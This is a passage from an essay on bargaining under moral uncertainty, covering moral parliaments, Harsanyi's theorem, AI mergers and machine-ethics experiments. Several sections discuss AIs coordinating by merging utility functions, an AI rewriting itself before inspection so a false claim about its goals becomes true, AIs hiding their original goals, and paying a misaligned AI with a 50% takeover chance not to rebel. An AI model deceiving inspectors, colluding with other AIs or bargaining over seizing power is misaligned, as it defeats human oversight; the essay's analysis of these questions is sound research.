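Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a more definite rule, which they call decisionism and adapt from earlier work by Hedden. Under this rule, a person's options are all the plans she can decide on now. Almost nobody can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of her life, but Jenny can decide on any of her four combinations, so she should treat them as her options and choose the compromise.

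The rule gives a principled reason to combine Jenny's choices, and it doesn't require an impossible calculation. However, its advice depends on what a person can keep in mind. Suppose Jenny has only seconds to decide whether to kill the one and is too panicked to think about her donation. Her only options are then to kill or not to kill, so the theories have nothing to trade. On the version of the marketplace that avoids lotteries, either act is permissible, though killing would be wrong if she were calmer. It seems odd that panic could make a killing permissible when her moral beliefs and the consequences are the same.

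The rule also can't combine a choice with one she doesn't foresee. If she learns about the $1 million a week after deciding whom to let die, she has missed the chance to trade. She could adopt a general policy in advance, such as giving any future windfall to extinction-risk work. But if policies that vague count as plans she can decide on, the rule is no longer much easier to apply than a bargain over her whole life.

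Timing matters even when Jenny foresees both choices. Suppose she adopts the compromise and lets the two people die on Monday, with the donation due on Tuesday. If she bargains afresh on Tuesday, only the donation is left to settle, and under the Nash rule she should toss a coin. The expected scores from that point are −0.5 on total utilitarianism and 9.5 on the commonsense theory. Total utilitarianism's delegates gave way on Monday in return for the donation, but now have only an even chance of getting it. If they had expected this, they would have refused the deal. Decisionism therefore needs a further rule that she keeps to a plan once she has adopted it. Under MEC on a fixed scale, she needs no such rule, because funding extinction-risk work is still the better choice on Tuesday.

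A lasting plan must also allow for changes in her moral beliefs. It could include a branch for each way her credences might change, and the delegates could bargain over all the branches, weighted by their probabilities. This solves the problem in principle but makes the plan even harder to work out.

### Trading before the facts are known

If delegates may bargain about the future, they can also make deals that depend on facts they haven't yet learned. Dai saw that such deals could have a startling effect on anyone who gives some credence to total utilitarianism. Such a person may care greatly about astronomical waste, the value lost when the universe's resources go unused instead of supporting worthwhile lives. The size of this potential loss depends on how much life and computation the universe can support.

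Dai imagines two people. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They think the universe is equally likely to be small or large. A small universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations, which is roughly what Dai took to be the best current estimate. A large one can support at least 3^^^3, which is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Tom promises Eve his entire $1 million if the universe is small, and she promises him $100,000 if it is large. Eve's expected gain is $450,000. Tom is also happy with the deal, because he thinks money can do incomparably more good in a large universe.

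Two theories held by one person could make the same kind of deal. Suppose she is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and egoism, and each theory starts with half her money. According to total utilitarianism, a dollar does a million times as much good in the large universe as in the small one, while egoism values it equally in both. If the theories bargain before she learns which universe she lives in, and both are equally likely, the Nash rule divides her money as follows.

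| | Total utilitarianism's share, large universe | Total utilitarianism's share, small universe |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50% | 50% |
| Nash deal | about 75% | 0% |

Egoism's average share rises from 50% to about 62.5%, and the good that total utilitarianism expects rises by about half. Then she learns that the universe is small. If the deal is binding, she should spend everything on herself, although she still thinks the two theories are equally likely to be true.

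The result is more extreme if a large universe seemed unlikely from the start. With a probability of one in a thousand, total utilitarianism gives up all the money in the small universe in exchange for all of it in the large one, where the stakes are enormous. The person then knows in advance that a theory with half her credence will almost certainly have no influence on what she does. Under MEC, by contrast, enormous stakes can let an improbable theory determine her choices.

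One reader objected that a parliament should make only deals that respond to later discoveries. A reply in the same discussion was that both sides support a deal that makes the person's choices less sensitive to new facts if the future turns out to be short. Egoism's delegates are glad to reduce total utilitarianism's power in any universe, and total utilitarianism's delegates will give up power in a small universe in exchange for more in a large one.

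Another reader doubted that a person could keep her side of the bargain in a large universe, since people who make huge sacrifices for the distant future may burn out and achieve less. That may limit how much total utilitarianism could gain, but it doesn't rule out a smaller deal like Eve's, in which she promised Tom only $100,000.

The same reader also thought that nobody needs an imaginary deal to see that learning the size of the universe should affect how she spends her money, because helping the distant future looks more valuable if the universe is large. This reasoning works for someone who can compare the theories' stakes. But in a marketplace without trades across unknown facts, each theory keeps its half however large the universe is.

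### Deals that nobody made

Lloyd rejects Dai's conclusion because it leaves a person governed by "the dead hand" of her past evidence. He asks which contracts her delegates would have made if they had known then what they know now, as he does when someone's moral beliefs change. Delegates who knew that the universe was small would not have made this trade, so total utilitarianism keeps its half.

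That seems the right answer for someone who has just learned that the universe is small. But if the delegates know that new evidence will cancel their deals, they can no longer make trades that depend on facts they haven't learned. Total utilitarianism gets 50% in both universes, and Lloyd's rule excludes the Nash deal, which both theories would prefer before the evidence arrives. The puzzle made Dai more sceptical of the moral parliament, but Dai also worried that forbidding trade between theories would likely lead to choices that are worse according to all of them.

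Someone might defend the old deal using updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it received its evidence. Dai asked whether to reason this way but did not commit to it. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai 2018) repeats the suggestion that it would be rational to act as if the deal had been made, but concedes that a total utilitarian may not accept this.

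If nobody made the deal, it is hard to see what could set its terms. In the example, total utilitarianism's share in the large universe is about 75% if the delegates think the two universes equally likely, but 100% if they give the large one a chance of one in a thousand. Someone who never considered the question has no earlier probability to use. It is also unclear how far back to place the bargain. If the delegates had bargained before the person knew whether she would become powerful, the delegate for a theory concerned mainly with personal honesty might have traded its influence over powerful people for more influence over everyone else. A prime minister and a postman with the same moral beliefs would then have different reasons to avoid lying, because of a bargain neither knew about.

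Jenny's compromise is easier to justify than Dai's deal. While both her choices are open, the compromise is better than tossing coins on both theories. But once a person knows that the universe is small, keeping Dai's deal is better on egoism and worse on total utilitarianism, so she can no longer defend it as better on every theory. The case for combining decisions that are still open therefore doesn't show that a person is bound by deals she might have made before she knew the facts.

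Dai also asked what delegates should do about facts that remain uncertain. A person could adopt a real plan today for each size the universe might turn out to be. The terms would then depend on her actual beliefs, and she could at least be said to have agreed to them. But once she learned the size, one of her theories would favour breaking the plan, and only her own resolve would stop her. Separate agents may be able to bind themselves more firmly, for example by merging into a single agent that permanently carries out the bargain.

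## Merging the utility functions of separate agents

Two agents that want to merge first negotiate the design of their successor, including the utility function it will maximise. They then build it where both can watch, so that neither can substitute a different program. Next they transfer their money, machines and information to it, perhaps gradually, and finally they shut themselves down.

The joint inspection, an idea Dai credits to Tim Freeman, is included because an existing agent can't easily prove what program it runs. Dai thinks verifying a new agent while building it is much easier.

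A simple game shows why neither agent has to trust the other first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose both players trust a construction service. Each sends it a program, the service builds one machine for each different program it receives, and each player may hand control of its move to a machine. Suppose both send a program that cooperates if both players have handed over control and otherwise defects. If both hand over control, each gets 3. If only one does, the player who holds back faces a machine that defects, and so gets at most 1. Holding back and defecting is also an equilibrium, but each player then gets only 1.

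The game assumes that a trusted service exists, which is the hardest part to achieve. One forum participant with business experience said that nearly every deal involves some cheating, of a new kind each time, and that two agents who promise to shut down simultaneously may not do so. Transferring resources gradually helps, because the agents can arrange each step so that any deviation by one benefits the other.

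Minds that can't merge might still modify themselves to pursue one combined utility function, with a third party verifying the change. Dai points out that this process may stop before everyone has joined, because once only two blocs remain, there is no third party to verify a change.

*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later forum post, predicts that AIs will be able to coordinate more easily than people and on a larger scale, for example by combining their utility functions. A common objection is that an AI built from a neural network may have no explicit utility function to combine. In reply, some forum participants suggest isolating the part of each network that evaluates outcomes and optimising for a weighted average of the two outputs. That might work if such a part exists and both agents can find it, but it is a much less secure basis for a merger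 than two explicit utility functions.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Dai proposed a weighted average of the agents' utilities without much argument. The economist John Harsanyi had supplied one in 1955, in a theorem about how to evaluate outcomes for a whole society. Applied to a merger, it has three assumptions:

- Each founder ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The successor also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
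- If every founder likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the successor, and if some founder also strictly prefers it, the successor does too.

It follows that the successor's utility function has this form, with positive weights:

U(A) = a₁ × u₁(A) + a₂ × u₂(A) + … + b

Here u₁(A) is the first founder's utility for option A, a₁ is that founder's weight, and b is a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

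If each founder gets the same expected utility from two lotteries, both founders are indifferent between them, so the successor must be too. The successor's utility for a lottery can therefore depend only on the founders' expected utilities. An agent that obeys expected utility theory values a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries exactly halfway between them. This is true of both founders and the successor, so when the founders' utilities move halfway from one pair of values to another, the successor's utility also moves halfway. The same holds for any other proportion, so the successor's utility must be a weighted sum of the founders' utilities plus a constant.

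*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a version of the proof that uses fruit. Ann likes apples best, Bob likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. The proof compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same even chance of a favourite fruit in both tosses, so the tosses must be equally good. If two coconuts count as 0, the apple and the strawberry together must therefore be worth the sum of what each is worth alone. This means a successor that obeys the theorem can't attach extra value to both founders doing well at once.

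Harsanyi wanted his theorem to support utilitarianism, and the standard objection is that the utilities in it may not measure anyone's wellbeing. That is a serious problem for a moral theory, but it doesn't matter to two agents who are merging, since each only wants its own preferences to count.

A successor that obeys expected utility without maximising a weighted sum of its founders' utilities can go against a preference they share. In the example of the donor's grants, suppose two agents build a successor that values compromise for its own sake. It assigns a utility of 6 each to the clinic and cage reform, and 7 to the weaker vaccine, which lay just below the line between them. It then prefers the weaker vaccine to a 45–55 lottery between the clinic and cage reform, although both founders would rather have the lottery.

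*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this point to an AI that serves all of humanity. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal to base such an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post warns that any rule other than a weighted sum could lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. This warning applies to a series of choices, as Jenny's coin tosses showed, but it is too strong for single choices. The Nash rule never picks an option when another is better for both sides, and the theorem doesn't rule it out because it violates independence.

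A real successor would probably respect unanimity only approximately, but the founders don't need a flawless design to get roughly what the theorem describes. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that the successor's utility function differs from some weighted sum of the founders' utility functions by at most half the size of the largest violation. For example, suppose that whenever all the founders like option A at least as much as option B, the successor rates A no more than 2 points below B. Its utility function is then within 1 point of some weighted sum for every option and lottery.

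The proof also requires all the agents to use the same probabilities. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines two AIs that find a locked safe. Each attempt to open it costs a dollar, which is worth 2 points to either AI, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ. On its own, each AI expects 2.7 points from trying its guess. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance, so it expects only 1.35 points from an attempt, less than the 2 it costs, and tries neither. Both AIs would refuse that merger, even though they want the same thing. Agents with the same beliefs avoid this problem because they only have to combine their goals.

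### What is left to negotiate

Once two agents accept Harsanyi's conditions, they have only the weights to bargain over. The table shows what their successor would do with the five grants, depending on the weight it gives to value system 1.

| Weight on system 1 | Successor's choice | System 1's score | System 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7/12 | Clinic | 10 | 0 |
| Between 3/8 and 7/12 | Vaccine | 5 | 7 |
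| Below 3/8 | Cage reform | 0 | 10 |

Each dividing line is the weight at which two options have equal totals. With a weight of w on system 1, the clinic scores 10w and the vaccine scores 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w, so they tie at w = 7/12, or about 0.583. The vaccine and cage reform tie at w = 3/8.

Suppose that without a merger the agents would draw lots for control of the grant, with the first having a 60% chance of winning. They would then expect 6 and 4 respectively. None of the three rows gives both agents at least that much. The second agent would refuse any weight above 7/12, and the first would refuse any weight below it.

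At exactly 7/12 the successor is indifferent between the clinic, the vaccine and every lottery over the two. Some of those lotteries are acceptable to both agents, including the 20–80 lottery that the Nash rule selected from a disagreement point of (0, 0). But the successor has no reason to choose that lottery over a guaranteed clinic, which would leave the second agent with nothing.

The problem arises because the Pareto frontier between the clinic and the vaccine is a straight line. On a curved frontier, each point is the single best option for some set of weights, so the weights alone can determine a compromise. One forum participant expects realistic agents, whose preferences are more complicated than these, to face mostly curved frontiers. Diminishing returns can produce such a curve, as they did for Jane's fortune.

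### Drawing the weights by lot

Two months after proposing mergers, Dai noticed the problem in a more dramatic case. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets 1 point if at least 60% of the universe becomes its item and 0 otherwise, so a peaceful even split would give both 0. Suppose their merged successor would have a 90% chance of success if it made paperclips and an 88% chance if it made staples. If it gives their goals equal weight, it will always make paperclips. The staple AI would do better to refuse unless the merger gave it close to an even chance of success.

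Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into an "irrational" one, which would strictly prefer a coin toss to either of its results. Someone later replied on the forum LessWrong that the AIs could hand over their power, toss a coin that both trust, and only then build a successor with one of the two goals. The staple AI would have a 44% chance of success and the paperclip AI a 45% chance. This seems to answer Dai's worry, because no agent violates expected utility theory. Each original AI accepts a gamble that it prefers to the alternative, and the successor maximises the utility function it was built with.

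The agents have to give up their resources before they toss the coin, because a loser who still held resources would have good reason to back out.

Choosing between the founders' original goals can be wasteful, though. With the five grants, it would lead to the clinic or cage reform but never the vaccine. A more general proposal is to bargain over a probability distribution for the weights and then draw one set from it. The two agents could agree on a 20% chance that system 1 has a weight of 0.7 and an 80% chance that it has a weight of 0.5. The successor would fund the clinic in the first case and the vaccine in the second, which is the lottery they wanted.

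Another suggestion is a tie-breaking rule. For instance, the successor might maximise the weighted sum and, among options with equal totals, choose the one the second founder likes best. At a weight of 7/12 this picks the vaccine. Such rules can select the ends of a flat stretch of the frontier but not the lotteries in between. They may be unnecessary when there are finitely many options, since drawing lots between corners of the frontier already reaches every point on its flat parts. They are useful where a flat stretch runs smoothly into a curved one, because no set of weights makes the point where they meet the only best option.

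The founders could also program the successor to break ties with a 20–80 lottery, but even a tiny change in the scores could remove the tie. If new evidence raised the clinic's score for the first founder from 10 to 10.1, the successor would fund the clinic for certain, and the second founder's expected score would fall from 5.6 to 0. Drawing the weights in advance avoids this problem, because after the same change a successor with a weight of 0.7 would still choose the clinic and one with a weight of 0.5 would still choose the vaccine.

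### Strength, outside options and threats

A merging agent's weight depends mostly on what it could get without the merger, whereas the donor's weights are her credences. *values handshakes*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes a story by the blogger Scott Alexander about an AI from Earth that makes paperclips and an AI from Andromeda that makes thumbtacks. The paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. Both know this, and both know that war would waste resources and might leave the winner vulnerable to someone else. They therefore rewrite themselves as a single AI that turns the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

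A weight of 0.6 doesn't generally lead to a 60% share of the resources. If both AIs value their products in direct proportion to the quantity, and all matter is equally good for making either, a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will make only paperclips. The story works only with diminishing returns, a lottery, or a successor with a different kind of goal.

The story also mentions that merging has an advantage when some matter is better for making paperclips and some for making thumbtacks. Suppose that a ton of matter from one half of the universe makes three paperclips or one thumbtack, and that the reverse is true of the other half. With any weight between 1/4 and 3/4 on paperclips, the successor uses each half for what it makes best. Each AI then gets 75% of what it could have made with the whole universe, which is better than a 60% or a 40% chance of everything. But the stronger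 AI gets no larger share than the weaker one, even if paperclips have the greater weight. To get more paperclips, it would have to negotiate a weight of 3/4 or more, or a lottery.

An agent's attitude to risk also affects how much it will demand in a deal. *Risk-Averse AIs*, an essay by the research group Forethought about paying misaligned AIs not to rebel, describes an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, it will accept only more than half the universe. An AI whose utility was the square root of its resources would accept anything above a quarter. Forethought adds that an offer of half the universe may not be credible, and that an AI that received so much might soon be able to seize the rest.

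Even an agent that is sure to lose a war can have a claim to a share in a merger if defeating it would use up a lot of resources. In one forum exchange, a participant argued that if a war against a paperclip maximiser would destroy resources worth X, people should merge with it instead and spend X/2 on paperclips. Another objected that this would encourage the AI to make itself harder to defeat, and so start an arms race. The first participant replied that rational agents would foresee the race and the resources it would consume, and settle on the terms it would have led to. To do this, they must agree on how a race and a war would go. An agent with a secret weapon may be unable to prove its strength without revealing the secret, although the other side could promise in advance to improve its offer if an agreed test confirmed the weapon.

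A threat can affect a bargain even if carrying it out would hurt the agent who made it. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that several standard solutions base payoffs on an imaginary contest in which each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. One of them, the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, applies when agents can transfer utility freely. It divides the best joint total equally, then transfers half of the contest's winning margin from the loser to the winner. If two agents can produce 20 points together, and the first would win the contest by 6 points, they get 13 and 7. The result is the same whether the contest would end with scores of 8 and 2 or 1 and −5, so an agent gains as much from being able to hurt the other as from being able to help itself.

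The agents' designers can choose a fallback that doesn't depend on force. In 2010 Dai suggested representing a group of people by building one AI for each person, with that person's utility function, and setting a date for a lottery to choose which AI would take over the universe. Until then the AIs would negotiate, with help in enforcing their agreements. If they all cooperated, it wouldn't matter which one won, because the winner would carry out the agreement. Dai then found that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already mentioned a very similar idea.

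This is close to Newberry and Ord's parliament, except that real AIs rather than imaginary delegates bargain before the lottery. Dai gave each person an equal chance. A critic doubted that powerful members of the group would give up their advantages. Dai replied that the odds could be changed without affecting the main idea, which was to combine preferences through supervised bargaining.

Yudkowsky had worried that a delegate might threaten an extremely harmful policy to gain leverage. Dai proposed removing this incentive by putting a floor under each AI's utility function, so that no outcome could count as worse than the lottery and a threat of disaster would have no effect. But an AI with such a floor would be indifferent between a mild disappointment and a catastrophe, so it might agree to risk the catastrophe for a small gain.

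An agent's weight, unlike the donor's credence in a theory, can rise because the agent has acquired an army or because the others would lose more by defeating it. It can fall to zero if the others can switch the agent off without loss. A merger on these terms may well be better than war for everyone involved, but that is no reason to think the compromise is morally right.

### Lying about goals, or changing them

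If the terms of a merger depend on the founders' preferences, each founder has a reason to misreport its own. Suppose the two agents agree to apply the Nash rule to the utilities they report, measured from (0, 0) and with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4. Honest reports lead to a 20% chance of the clinic. If the first agent claims that the vaccine, which is the compromise option, is worth only 4 to it instead of 5, the clinic's chance rises to a third. By its true preferences, the first agent's expected score then rises from 6 to about 6.67, while the second's falls from 5.6 to about 4.67.

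Inspecting the other agent's program would expose a simple lie. But an agent could rewrite itself before the inspection so that the lie became true. In an example from a forum discussion, an AI demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. If the claim is false, the AI can replace itself with a version that does get angry, and the joint construction process will then confirm the claim. The new version would bargain harder, and the old one might think the extra cake was worth the change.

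Dai suggested that agents should instead investigate what each of them originally wanted, using historical records and reconstructions of how each was trained. A superintelligent AI might make a good guess. The objection is that the other AI would be just as capable of hiding its original goals, and that a sincere change of mind can look the same as a disguise. Agents might also develop ways to open themselves to inspection if the other side does the same. Inspection would show what an agent wants now, but it might not show whether the agent adopted those goals for the sake of the negotiation.

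People can also manipulate the bargaining when they program the agents that will represent them. Someone who really wants 6 units of a good could build an AI to seek 12, then let it give up the extra 6 in return for concessions on something else. Moral theories held by one person can't manipulate bargaining in these ways. The person may deceive herself about what a theory implies, but the theory has no interests for her deception to serve.

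### Geometric averages and fairness

Some writers think the difficulty with flat frontiers is a reason to give up the weighted sum. The researcher Scott Garrabrant has argued for a weighted geometric average, which multiplies utilities, as the Nash rule does, instead of adding them. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a successor that used this average would divide money 60–40 between two founders for whom each dollar is worth as much as the last, just as the Nash rule divided James's donations.

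Merging this way means giving up the independence axiom, which Garrabrant thinks rational agents should be willing to do. In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. The following numbers fit the example and give Alice and Bob equal weight.

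| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

The couple chooses Boston if California is not a possibility. When it is, they plan to go to Atlanta if the offer falls through, because Bob already does so well in expectation that it seems fair for Alice to have her way in the remaining cases. This violates independence, because adding the same 80% chance of California to both options shouldn't change how Atlanta compares with Boston.

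A critic might say that someone could exploit Alice and Bob, because once the offer has fallen through, they ought to prefer Boston and pay a little to switch from Atlanta. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they are still following the plan that was fair when they made it. Another critic points out that Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant assumes that no adequate payment is possible, which is plausible for a decision about where to spend the rest of their lives.

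Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Diamond, in 1967, and Epstein and Segal, in 1992, also resisted Harsanyi's conclusion by rejecting independence. A defender of Harsanyi answers that a group whose choices violate independence has a decision procedure and not a preference. The procedure may help keep the members honest or make a deal acceptable, but on this view only a weighted sum counts as what the group wants. Garrabrant asks why the couple can't have preferences if Bob, who also has conflicting desires, can.

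A mathematical result about the two kinds of average makes the disagreement look smaller. If every utility is positive, any outcome on the Pareto frontier that maximises a weighted sum also maximises a geometric average with these weights:

geometric weight of agent i = (linear weight of i × utility of i) / (total of these products for all agents)

In the 20–80 lottery between the clinic and the vaccine, the founders' utilities are 6 and 5.6 and the linear weights are 7/12 and 5/12. Multiplying each utility by its weight gives 3.5 and about 2.33. Scaled to sum to 1, these become geometric weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the original exponents in the Nash rule. The linear weights leave the successor indifferent between this lottery and many others, but the geometric weights make it the single best choice. Geometric weights also avoid sudden jumps. When system 1's linear weight passes 7/12, system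 2's score drops from 7 to 0. With geometric weights, the clinic's chance rises steadily from 0 to 100% as system 1's weight rises from 0.5 to 1.

Running the formula in reverse for the couple gives Alice a linear weight of about 0.79. A successor that maximised the weighted sum with that weight would go to California if it could and otherwise to Atlanta, as the couple planned, without violating independence. If California had never been possible, the same calculation would have given Alice a weight of 2/3, and the successor would have gone to Boston. The choices seem inconsistent because the couple strikes a different bargain in each situation, and each bargain sets different weights.

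A weighted sum can carry out the couple's plan, so an agent with coherent preferences can represent a voluntary agreement. This contradicts one advocate of geometric averages, who suggests treating Harsanyi's theorem as an impossibility result showing that no such agent can. On a flat frontier the founders also need a lottery, but they can hold it before they switch the successor on. Fairness can therefore shape the negotiations without being one of the successor's own values. The founders lose something by leaving it out only if the successor later faces choices they didn't foresee, because it will then apply the old weights even where they would have struck a different bargain.

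## Trials in software and with human judges

Making a machine act under moral doubt requires turning one of these rules into code. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) made an early attempt in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Their agents moved around small grids where a runaway trolley was heading for a group of people. In the simplest grid, the agent could reach a switch and divert the trolley onto one bystander. Other grids added a large man the agent could push onto the track, a guard it would have to lie to first, or a way to set off a "doomsday" that harmed a great many people.

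Ecoffet and Lehman divided each agent's credence between utilitarianism, which counted every harm, and deontology, which mostly counted harms the agent caused. They set the scores for both theories and tried a wide range of credences.

### Votes in a trolley world

They named their first rule Nash voting after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, not after Nash's bargaining rule. Each theory has a sub-agent with the same voting budget, which it can use to vote for or against any action. At every step the program multiplies each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory, takes the action with the highest total and reduces each sub-agent's budget according to the votes it cast. The sub-agents learn to vote in whatever way gets the best results by their theory's standards.

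In the simplest grid, the theory with more credence always won, however many people the trolley threatened. Both sub-agents spent their whole budgets even when little was at stake. When two trolleys came in a row and the sub-agents didn't know how many people the second would threaten, they saved some votes if little was at stake the first time.

A grid with three options revealed another failure. X is the number of people on the main track.

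| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley onto two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

If X is 10, diverting the trolley is nearly the best option on both theories. Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor artefacts of training, because the side with more credence could always impose its preferred option. The sub-agents sometimes reached the compromise if they had trained against opponents with randomly varied goals. But compromises in Newberry and Ord's parliament depend on binding deals, which the sub-agents had no way to make, so these results aren't evidence against bargaining.

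The second rule, variance voting, replaces strategic votes with each theory's actual scores, rescaled to have equal variance. It chose the compromise when the credences were close, and it responded to the number of people at risk even when there was only one trolley. It could do this because it averages each theory's variance over all the situations the agent meets, as in the broad version of variance normalisation. The agent doesn't need a prior over every possible decision, but only because its designers choose the world it trains in. Its own choices also affect which situations it meets, so the scale and its behaviour depend on each other. Both stabilised in these experiments, though Ecoffet and Lehman also describe a case in which they never would.

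Variance voting failed when the agent could set off the doomsday, which scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. The agent never did so, but having the option made the agent much more likely to let the trolley run on. If five people are always on the main track and the agent makes a single decision, it diverts the trolley without the doomsday option whenever its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With the option, it needs a credence above about 89%, because the doomsday widens the spread of the utilitarian scores, as the rat experiments did for one of Abdullah's theories. Nash voting avoided this problem.

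Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend either rule over the other. They cite Arrow's theorem, which implies that a deterministic voting system must sometimes violate unanimity or let irrelevant options affect the result, unless one voter always decides. But the theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, and MEC on a fixed common scale avoids all three faults. The experiments show how the two rules behave without such a scale, but not which decisions were right, because the experimenters invented the scores.

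### Discarding extreme scores

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, keep the common scale but change how the scores are averaged. They imagine a firefighting robot with time for only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right room and will die without help. There is a 50% chance that four residents are behind the door on the left. The robot's utilitarian theory scores choosing the left room at −1 and the right room at −2. Its deontological theory, which treats helping someone in plain danger as an overriding duty, scores them at −10,000 and −1,000.

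The robot gives utilitarianism a credence of 99% because nearly all the people it serves support that theory. Under MEC, the left room still scores −100.99 and the right room −11.98, so the theory with 1% credence determines the choice.

Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives to the ordinary weighted average. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the weight from the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest, and a weighted median takes the score in the middle. Either would send the robot to the left room, provided the trimmed mean discards at least 1% of the weight at each end. They prove that MEC is maximally fanatical, that the trimmed mean is less so, and that the weighted median is not fanatical at all.

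The median achieves this but has serious drawbacks. With only two theories, the median is the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence, so the rule becomes the favourite-theory rule and ignores the stakes. It also requires more comparison between theories than MEC does, because moving one theory's zero point can change which score is in the middle and so which option wins. Szabo and colleagues explicitly assume that such comparisons make sense. The trimmed mean seems the better compromise, though someone still has to decide how much to trim.

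In a later case, the robot must choose between saving an unconscious patient and a store of insulin that many diabetics will need if a blockade continues. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, point out that the robot can't forecast the blockade reliably. They suggest lowering its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates the insulin but not when it evaluates the patient.

Szabo and Modgil show that under MEC and similar rules, the robot may then choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose option A scores 10 and 2 on two theories, and option B scores 9 and 1. If the robot uses credences of 10% and 90% to evaluate A but 50% each to evaluate B, A's total is 2.8 and B's is 5. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily a fault. It looks like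 one, however, because a poor forecast should lower the good expected from saving the insulin, not the probability that utilitarianism is true. If the robot corrects for the forecast in the utilitarian score, it can use the same credences for both options, and the reversal can't occur.

### Planning by anticipated objections

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses neither credences nor exchange rates. In its test case, Hal has lost his insulin and can either wait 200 minutes for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying, and Carla has a 10% chance if he takes hers.

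The planner considers every way each plan could end. It records an objection when, according to one of the theories, another plan could have ended better and had better prospects from the start. It then adds up the objections to each plan, weighted by the probability of each ending, and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

When Hal's welfare and Carla's had equal rank, the planner chose to steal the insulin, with an objection score of 0.109. Adding an absolute rule against stealing at the same rank raised the score to 0.237 but didn't change the decision. When Carla's welfare ranked first, Hal had to stay at home, because no risk to her was permissible. In another run, the rule allowed stealing with compensation, and Carla's welfare ranked below Hal's. Hal then left as much money as he could, and the score was 0.147.

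The people responsible for the system rank the theories, with ties allowed. A higher-ranked theory blocks objections from lower ones whenever it prefers the plan, however slightly, which gives it the same power as a favourite theory. The planner counts objections from equally ranked theories separately, so splitting one theory into two identical copies would double its influence.

The program took less than a tenth of a second on a problem with 286 combinations of state and time, but Kolker and colleagues expect its computing demands to grow exponentially and recommend it only for small problems. The main evidence that its choices are good is that they match intuition in one invented case.

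### One parliament under several rules

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, built the *Moral Parliament Tool*, which lets anyone see how much the choice of rule matters. A user fills a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, in proportion to her credence in each, and chooses a rule for dividing money among up to 19 hypothetical projects. Each worldview has scores from 0 to 1 for the importance of things such as animals, future people and avoiding risk. The tool combines these scores with the size and type of each project's effects.

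In one trial, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism community using a 2019 survey in which 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. The survey didn't ask about every worldview in the tool, so the researchers used their own judgement to assign many of the seats. They then applied different rules to the same parliament and the same nine projects.

| Rule | Where the money goes |
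|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Reducing global catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and reducing risks from AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A spread of causes, with surprisingly little for global health |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of causes |

In another trial, every worldview had equal representation, and the researchers multiplied by ten the size of the effects of a campaign to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. The campaign had done badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. After the change, it became a favourite under MEC and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. Nash bargaining responded because the change improved one project relative to the others, rather than only changing the units.

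The shared marks from 0 to 1 also supply the exchange rate that MEC needs, but only by stipulation, since a worldview on which everything matters ten times as much would get the same marks. The researchers chose the default sizes of the projects' effects partly because they produced intuitive rankings, so the allocations aren't evidence about where real donors should give. The differences between the rules' allocations are more informative, because every rule used the same credences and projects.

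The same contrast appears when people disagree about how to weigh saving a life against raising incomes. Rethink Priorities notes that a minority who think no gain in income could outweigh a life would have very little influence if a donor used the median view, but could have far more under MEC or approval voting.

### Language models as judges and delegates

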